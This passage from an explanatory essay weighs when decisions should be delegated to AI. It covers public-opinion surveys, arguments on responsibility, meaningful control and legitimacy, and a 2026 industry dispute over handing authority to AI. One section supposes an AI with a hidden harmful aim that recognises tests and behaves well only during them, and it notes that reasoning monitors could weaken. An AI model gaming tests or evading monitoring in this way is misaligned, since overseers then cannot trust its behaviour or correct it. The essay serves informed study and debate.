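| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to show by experiment that the people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. Green suggests starting with cheap tests on members of the public, then testing the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring their overrides once it is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's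 approval before using surveillance technology.

This is a better rule than requiring a human signature, because it requires evidence of what the signature is supposed to achieve. Its main weakness is that it puts the burden of proof only on the algorithm. Without evidence either way, decisions are left to people, who may be slow, inconsistent or biased. Meehl's comparisons suggest that people will often be no more accurate than a simple formula, and sometimes less accurate. An agency could correct the imbalance by measuring its existing decisions by the same standard before it decides whether to use the algorithm.

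Short experiments will also miss failures that take months to develop. A Tempe operator might have passed a one-hour attention test and still have stopped watching after weeks of uneventful driving. Uber would have learned more from ongoing checks, and it already had the videos it needed. The army could have included friendly aircraft in Patriot drills and counted how many the crews shot down. Military planners could plant outdated records in targeting exercises and count how many the software and the staff each catch.

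Public approval is harder to apply to weapons than to welfare systems. A published legal justification for Robodebt would probably have exposed the averaging rule before it was applied to hundreds of thousands of people. Armed forces will not publish how they choose targets, so a legislature or an independent inspector with access to secret records would have to examine the evidence for the public.

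## What people say they are willing to delegate

If the public had to approve government algorithms, as Green proposes, approval would depend largely on what people are willing to delegate. In recent surveys, many people would let an AI book a trip or draft a message, but few would let it decide who gets a job, a loan or parole. Most want a person involved in reading medical scans even if the AI is more accurate.

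### Everyday tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario per area, which produced 2,601 evaluations. The main question asked how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

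| Area | Example of a task | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Finding possible explanations for symptoms | 1.95 |
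| Creative work | Drafting a story | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

People handed over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They disagreed sharply in some areas, which the averages don't show. In personal finance, people gave the AI everything in 17% of answers and nothing in 19%. Refusals were most common in mental health, at 32%.

The ranking depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose. The physical health category included planning workouts as well as explaining symptoms, so its score is weak evidence of whether people would let an AI diagnose them. Each task received fewer than 60 answers on average, too few to compare tasks reliably. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found a similar divide among Americans in general, who were comfortable with AI for proofreading or online searches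 but less so for medical diagnoses, taxes, finances or driving taxis.

Trust had the strongest link with wanting more automation. After adjustment for the area of life, the person's background and their other answers, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale. They wanted 0.20 points more for each extra point of wanting the AI to lead, and 0.07 more for each extra point of expected savings. People who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more than those who had not. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 points less automation. Concern about privacy had no clear link with the amount of automation wanted after adjustment.

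These links do not show what would change people's minds about delegating. Someone who wants an AI to do a task will probably also say that they trust it and want it to lead, so the two strongest factors nearly restate the preference they are supposed to explain. The link with fulfilment is weaker but more informative, because it suggests some people would keep doing a task themselves even if the AI could do it perfectly.

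Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a person makes the final decision. For example, one participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. The researchers also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 26% asked for both.

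But only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. This probably understates the wish for control, since the question was about how the AI should work, not who should decide. Still, evidence that many people want to keep the final decision has to come mainly from surveys with direct questions about it.

### Workers and AI experts

Workers often see more need for human involvement in their tasks than AI experts do. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers to rate 844 computer-based tasks across 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. The scale ran from 1 (the AI needs no human collaboration) to 5 (human involvement is essential).

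Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining quarter.

Shao and colleagues present the workers' ratings as how much involvement they wanted, but the workers were rating how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", which depends on what the AI can do. The gap between workers' and experts' ratings may therefore reflect different beliefs about AI more than different wishes. Experts probably know more about the technology, and workers know more about what can go wrong in their jobs. The ratings date from January to May 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then, so experts might now see even less need for people.

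Workers also rated how much they wanted an AI to do each task for them completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46% of tasks overall, but for only 17% in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might put them out of work. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the experts' views of what AI could already do (0.17 out of a possible 1).

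Workers have a reason to say they are needed, and people who build AI may overrate it. Figures from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, show a similar gap, with 84% of AI experts but only 44% of the US public expecting AI to have a positive impact on medical care.

### Decisions about jobs, parole and health

Most of Wheeler's scenarios concerned tasks in people's own lives. People are much more reluctant to let institutions use AI to make decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 US adults about decisions on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each decision, fewer than one in ten people would let an unsupervised AI have the final say, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement.

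Support for AI as an assistant was also limited, at 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. So only about a quarter of Americans clearly support giving AI an advisory role in parole decisions like the one the risk score has in Dane County's bail hearings. The Rutgers survey recruited people online without random sampling, then weighted the answers to match the population. It is still a better guide to general opinion than Wheeler's sample, in which 54% used language models at least daily, while 27% of the Rutgers respondents used AI every day.

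*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest international survey of patients' views on medical AI, with answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries in 2023. In one question, patients chose how they would like to receive a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors.

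| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Both together, doctors decide | 72.9% |
| Both together, equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Yet 43% of the same patients agreed that they would trust "a highly accurate AI" to make a vital decision for them, and only 30% disagreed. The two results are compatible, since a person can trust an AI and still prefer a doctor who is equally good. In the first question, the AI was no more accurate than the doctors, so the answers don't show whether patients would give up any accuracy to keep a doctor in charge. The hospitals surveyed whoever was available and willing, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

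Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to that test. In March 2026, its pollsters asked a random sample of 1,397 US adults what they would rely on if an AI were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, while 14% chose the human alone and 3% the AI alone.

The question did not say how accurate the radiologist and the AI would be together, so choosing the combination does not necessarily mean that people would sacrifice accuracy for human involvement. Many respondents may have expected complementarity, meaning that the two together would be more accurate than either alone, which most experiments have not found when the AI is the stronger party. Pollsters could test this by giving the accuracy of all three arrangements, for instance 90% for the radiologist, 94% for the AI and 92% for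 the two together. The 14% who chose the human alone are a clearer sign that people care about something besides accuracy, unless they did not believe the premise that the AI was more accurate.

Attitudes vary between countries. For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI taking on the work of doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the US, especially of AI doctors and judges, and lower in Japan, China and Turkey. The researchers attribute this fear to a belief that AI lacks the qualities a role requires. If they are right, a country's attitude could change as people's beliefs about AI change.

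Many people also doubt that governments will keep humans in charge. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average across its member countries, 37% were confident that government agencies using AI would maintain human oversight and final authority in critical areas, while 36% were not. More people expected AI to improve services (43%) than to treat the population fairly (35%). These figures measure expectations rather than preferences, so someone who strongly wants a human to decide could be either confident or not confident that one will.

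In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) of Americans, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. By the US military's account, a human did make the final decision before the strike on the school in Minab. The survey question covers formal authority without specifying what the human must do, but respondents presumably also wanted the person to have enough time and information to use that authority.

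### When people have a real choice

People's behaviour is sometimes more favourable to AI than their answers suggest. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice picked the AI interviewer, although human recruiters still decided whom to hire. *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026), by the consultancy EY, reports that 16% of more than 18,000 respondents had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. EY's examples include filling shopping carts and routine banking, so this does not contradict widespread opposition to AI deciding on parole.

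Reluctance about medical AI also affects what people do. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by Longoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers offered people a free stress diagnosis. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40% enrolled when told a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when told a computer would, although both groups received the same information about accuracy. The gap is substantial but much smaller than the one between the 73% of hospital patients who wanted doctors to decide and the 4% who wanted AI alone. Many people who would choose a doctor over an AI may accept the AI if that is what they are offered.

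The same article describes an experiment in which Chen and Cui showed 1,762 American adults descriptions of a doctor that were identical except for the information about AI. People trusted the doctor less, and were less willing to seek care, when the description mentioned AI assistance. Patients may therefore prefer a doctor with AI when a survey lists the options, but lose confidence after learning that their own doctor uses it.

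People's willingness to delegate can also change with use. In Wheeler's survey, people who had used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, and experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often than beginners do. But people who already favored automation may be more likely to start using AI and keep using it. This could explain both patterns, so neither shows how much using AI would change a reluctant person's mind.

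### What preferences can settle

Preferences matter most when people value making the decision or doing the task themselves. If someone keeps a diary to work out what they think, having an AI write better entries would defeat the purpose. Evidence of the AI's accuracy could not show that this person is wrong to write their own. The same goes for an illustrator who wants help with invoices but not with drawing. A company that automated the drawing might produce more, but it should take the illustrator's loss into account.

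Patients' views also matter in deciding how a system should trade missed diagnoses against false alarms. Busch and colleagues asked patients which AI they would prefer, and 46% chose one that misses almost no diagnoses but often gives false alarms, while 36% chose one that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. Comparing arrangements by expected harm requires this kind of judgment, and neither engineers nor doctors have special authority over it. However, the question gave no numbers, so the answers don't show whether patients think one missed cancer is worse than 20 needless recalls.

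Preferences can also affect results, because a service helps only those who use it. Screening in the MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. At those rates, a programme using AI would find fewer cancers in total than one without it if AI put off more than 22% of the women who would otherwise attend. In Longoni's study, enrolment for a stress diagnosis was 35% lower with a computer than with a human. There is little reason to expect screening attendance to fall that much where radiologists still make the decisions, but a programme that removed them should measure attendance as well as accuracy.

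Preferences are much weaker evidence of which arrangement makes fewer errors. In 2026, Gallup found that Americans still thought AI performed worse than people on every task it had also asked about in 2023. These tasks included driving a car, although the share who thought AI was worse at it had fallen by seven points. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities. Respondents may have been thinking of other cars or worse roads, but a poll can't disprove crash data. Using AI often doesn't guarantee good judgment about it either. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, yet they judged only 49% of statements about it correctly, about the same as everyone else.

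It also matters whose preferences count. A traveller who lets an AI book a bad hotel bears most of the consequences, but when a manager insists on choosing employees personally, the applicants bear the consequences of any mistakes. Among patients, those with the most at stake may disagree with the majority. Half of the patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health. The second group had only 196 people, and bad experiences of medicine may explain some of their distrust. Still, a hospital that followed the average answer would mostly be following the wishes of people who were less ill.

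## Arguments of principle for and against delegating decisions

Someone can accept that an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do and still object to letting it decide. Others think it is wrong to keep a person in charge when more people die as a result. More data on accuracy would not end this disagreement, because it is partly about what else matters in a decision.

### If the AI makes fewer mistakes

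The simplest argument for delegation has two premises. People should make decisions that affect others in whatever way does the least expected harm, and for some decisions an AI alone does less harm than a person, with or without AI help. If both are true, insisting that a person make those decisions causes avoidable harm. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) attributes this reasoning to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. They think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

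In the earlier example, a radiologist with AI read 92% of difficult scans correctly, and the AI alone read 94% correctly. Giving the radiologist the final say would therefore add 200 wrong readings per 10,000 difficult scans. Giving a person the final say can also make decisions less fair if that person treats one group worse than the AI does.

The factual premise needs evidence for each kind of decision, and the argument favours people wherever they do less harm. In Dane County, for instance, following the risk score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judges' decisions did. The moral premise is also open to doubt, since people may care who makes a decision as well as how good it is. According to Mills, Amodei has said that people will often want to keep control even where an AI would decide better. Anyone who takes this view should be willing to say roughly how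 much extra harm they would accept. Two hundred misread scans seem a lot to accept for a radiologist's signature, but many people would accept a less efficient parliament to keep its members human.

### Consistency and audits

Another argument for delegation starts from the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. Two judges may rule differently on the same file, and so may one judge on different days, whereas a program with fixed settings can give the same answer every time. An auditor can also test the program in a way that nobody can test a judge, by running it on thousands of files and changing only the defendant's race or address.

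But a consistent program also repeats its mistakes, as Robodebt did when it applied the same unlawful averaging rule to everyone. A language model may not be consistent, because rewording a question can change its answer. And a system can pass an audit for the wrong reason. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. More photographs of the same kind would not have revealed the fault, so an auditor had to think of showing the classifier a husky in the snow.

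Once someone thinks of such a test, however, it is easy to run, while the irrelevant details that sway a judge are much harder to find. The argument is therefore sound when outsiders can test the same version of the system that makes the decisions. It can also justify using AI without delegating decisions to it. For example, a court could use an AI to find cases in which its judges treated similar defendants differently, and leave the rulings to the judges.

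### Decisions too fast or too numerous for people

Sometimes no person can make or check a decision. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. He also mentions software that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building, which handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to supervise. In such cases, the alternative to the machine's decision may be a worse machine or no decision.

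People can still exercise control in advance by choosing where a system may operate and when it must stop. For example, airline pilots normally follow their collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they can overrule it in circumstances described in the airline's policies. Pilots and engineers can take their time working out those policies.

The argument that there are too many decisions for people to check is weaker when automation created the workload. There were more Robodebt bills than officers could check, for example, only after the government automated the process. An organisation in that position could make fewer decisions instead. This objection has little force in the case of the patient without a pathologist, who gains nothing if the clinic makes fewer diagnoses.

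### If rivals delegate

A company or an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. According to Mills, Amodei argued in February that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. The invented payoffs below illustrate this pressure. Each pair lists country A's result, then country B's.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
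|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |
| **A delegates** | 5, −10 | −4, −4 |

A does better by delegating whether B delegates (−4 rather than −10) or not (5 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both delegate and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither delegated.

This is a good reason for either country to delegate if it has no way to restrain the other. It is an equally good reason for them to seek an agreement, since both would gain from one they could enforce. Enforcement would be difficult because, although inspectors can count missiles, an army could remove a human approval step with a software update after they leave. The argument also assumes that delegation brings an advantage, which it may not if the faster system shoots down friendly aircraft.

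### The responsibility gap

Matthias mainly asks who can justly take the blame when a machine does harm. He argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. When an ordinary machine works as its manual describes, the operator meets this condition. When it is defective, the manufacturer is responsible. This division of responsibility no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

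Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm that learned from data the rover gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

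AI agents make it more pressing to settle who is responsible for a decision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible, and that responsibility is harder to assign when many agents contribute to one result. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may be spread so widely that it loses its force.

Several philosophers reject the argument or its conclusion. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) considers a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person, and argues that the commander had control because they chose to activate it. This is convincing if the commander knew the weapon was unreliable, just as a drunk driver is to blame for choosing to drink before driving, but less so if careful tests had given no warning. Kiener (2025) argues that the real difficulty is that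 so many people are responsible. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, for instance, a doctor might be glad not to have to choose.

Even if the responsibility gap is real, it is a weak reason to keep a less accurate human decider. Suppose that human drivers would kill 50 people a year in a city and driverless cars would kill ten. Keeping the human drivers to have someone to blame would mean 40 more deaths a year. Victims can also be compensated when nobody is at fault, since the law can make a company pay for the harm its product does. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The gap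 matters more for punishment and for the incentive to take care. It is a good reason to decide who will answer for a system before anyone uses it.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" of weapons without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, which they also apply to civilian systems.

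Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the system has to detect the children and call it off. The wolf classifier failed this condition because it tracked snow.

Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In one of their examples, no single person understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The reported misunderstanding between military staff and Palantir before the Minab strike was similar.

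On this account, someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. A commander could have meaningful control without approving each attack, if they understood the weapon and used it only where it would act as they intended. But a decision can be bad even when the person making it has full control. For example, a commander with full control of an attack acts unlawfully if they knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war.

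The argument against delegation is that decisions about life and basic rights should stay under meaningful human control, and that many AI systems do not meet the conditions for such control. The weakness is that the conditions don't specify whose reasons count, which ones are relevant or how reliably the system must respond to them, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. The conditions are more useful to engineers, because they point to things that could be fixed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had its own lanes.

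### Legitimacy and the right to a human decision

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher argues that government by algorithm can be illegitimate even when its decisions are good. He thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it, and that relying on algorithms makes both harder. He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, which is that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. He doubts that either resisting algorithms or helping people keep up with them would work without sacrificing other things people value.

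Human government is often hard to understand too. Few citizens could explain their country's tax code, and a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. People also don't need to understand a whole system to contest what it does to them. Someone with a false Robodebt bill needed to know which income figure the system had used, and needed an official to look at their payslips. But somebody independent had to understand the averaging rule to see that it was unlawful. Danaher's argument therefore supports giving individuals reasons and giving outside examiners full access, and it counts against delegation where a government can do neither.

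Some people go further and claim a right to a human decision, which EU privacy law partly recognises. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines possible justifications, including accuracy, the chance to take part, and the quality of the reasons people receive. He finds that none supports a general right. A human decision may be less accurate than a machine's, and a person can give poor reasons or none. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

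Calibration in the narrow statistical sense would not be enough. If 28% of defendants commit a new crime, a program that gives every defendant a 28% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a judge distinguish between them. A useful right would also have to cover how well the system distinguishes between people and which errors it makes.

Huq's criticism does not apply to the view that some decisions are wrong for a machine to make, no matter how well it makes them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the Holy See, among others, has taken this position on machines that control life and death. One possible defense is that a person facing death is owed a decision by someone who understands what dying means. No measurement of accuracy could refute that. But a person killed by mistake is no better off for having been killed by a soldier rather than a machine, and a defender of this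 view has to explain why respect for those killed matters more than reducing the number of deaths.

### When nobody can verify an AI's aims

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as they give up more control to an AI system. They object most to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and they prefer agents that leave people some control. Driverless taxis are a partial counterexample, since they have a lot of autonomy but cause few injuries. But a taxi does a narrow job in a limited area and, unlike an agent that writes its own code, cannot take on new kinds of action.

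A broader version of this worry is that good behaviour may not reveal what an AI is trying to do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has a harmful hidden aim, and that such an AI would misbehave in 5% of tests. If the AI passes 100 independent tests, the chance that it has the aim falls to less than 0.1%. But if an AI with the aim would recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, the chance remains 10%.

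Developers acknowledge that they have not solved this problem. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who says the company does not yet have a plan to align *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) with human aims. Developers can monitor many models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. But Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

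People also delegate to generals and bankers whose minds they can't read, but a disloyal general needs the cooperation of other people, who have different aims and can refuse. Thousands of copies of one model may share the same hidden aim. The objection is strongest for systems that can take many kinds of action and do irreversible damage, and much weaker for a program that can only score a mammogram.

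### How small delegations could add up

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could take over these roles one at a time. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, because they get the savings while everyone shares the loss of human influence. As institutions come to need people less, people would have less power to reverse the process.

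In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, makes a similar argument about the state. He points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials who were willing to cooperate, and people who were willing to pay taxes. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could end that dependence. A constitution might still promise people a vote, but their authority would be only formal, because they could no longer back it up by refusing to work or fight.

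Governments funded by oil are a rough historical comparison. They have less need to tax their citizens, and many are undemocratic, though researchers dispute how far oil is the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on the public economically, but Norway still needs people to run its army and ministries.

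Another reply is that AI could strengthen people's influence, for instance by helping citizens understand a bill or find common ground, though it could weaken their influence in other ways at the same time. The argument does not show that any particular delegation is wrong, and a ministry that refused to automate its payroll would do almost nothing to prevent people from losing influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the remedy has to address the total amount of delegation, for example by keeping certain powers in human hands however much delegating them would save.

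People may also lose influence because they no longer understand what is going on. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel between AI companies on 25 November 2026, when Axios published Mills's article. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she reported that some Anthropic employees believe people will eventually cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that doing so safely would often be right. The article does not show how many employees hold this view. Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks, including a February interview in which he favoured turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told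 her that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Three days earlier, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if curing cancer meant losing all control over the future, it would be "a terrible sales pitch".

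Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post. Amodei compared government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have long promised faster and better decisions, and said that societies should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if the promise were true. He distinguished this from letting an AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives, but saw reasons for limits where AI builds its own successors, jobs disappear too fast, people can't trust an AI's safety research, or people would rather do something themselves.

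He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios told Newsweek it stood by its report. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This proposal is more than a slogan, but Amodei had also proposed limits, and Castro suggests that the executives' views may be closer than their rhetoric implies.

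Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Dario Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, and added that no AI company has a better plan than some form of handover, apart from not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, wrote that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argued that a legitimate democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such systems at all.

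Dean Ball told an audience at Harvard in October that there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

### Judges, doctors and commanders

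Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing people is clearest when a task serves someone who asked for it, and harder to apply to professions that exercise power over others.

A bail decision is part of governing because it uses the state's power to lock someone up, although it resembles a task in that it concerns one file and has a few possible outcomes. Amodei's post contains two standards that could conflict here: AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes, and people should make the decisions of government. If an elected legislature let an AI set bail, published its rules and could repeal the law at any time, the arrangement would meet the first standard but not the second. A right of appeal to a judge would partly reconcile them, provided the judge had time to look at the case afresh. Legal research and drafting remain tasks as long as the judge really decides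 the case.

In medicine, the distinction mostly holds when the patient consents. A patient who lets an AI read a scan can ask for another opinion and refuse treatment. The distinction fails when a doctor detains a psychiatric patient against their will or decides who gets the last intensive care bed. Many medical tasks also involve a small act of government. For example, whoever sets the threshold for recalling women after a mammogram decides, for all of them, how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found.

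Military commanders' decisions are the hardest case for delegation. Shooting down a missile over empty sea is close to a purely technical task, but deciding whether to strike a building means weighing a military gain against the lives of the people inside. Those people have not consented to the risk, and they cannot vote in the country that attacks them, so democratic control of the weapon gives them no say.

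Amodei's position on weapons depends on more than this line. Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* discusses Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which barred using Claude for autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop that restriction, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Amodei still says that such weapons may one day be needed. That view is compatible with the restriction if he objects to the unreliability of present systems and not to autonomous killing as such.

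The tracing condition is a more demanding test for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. This includes the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians may be present, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A general who can't answer these questions doesn't have meaningful control, even if a democratic government approved the weapon.

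Scale can also turn an ordinary task into a form of government. Someone rejected by one employer's AI can apply elsewhere, but if most employers in a country screened applicants with the same model, that person would face the same judgment for nearly every job.
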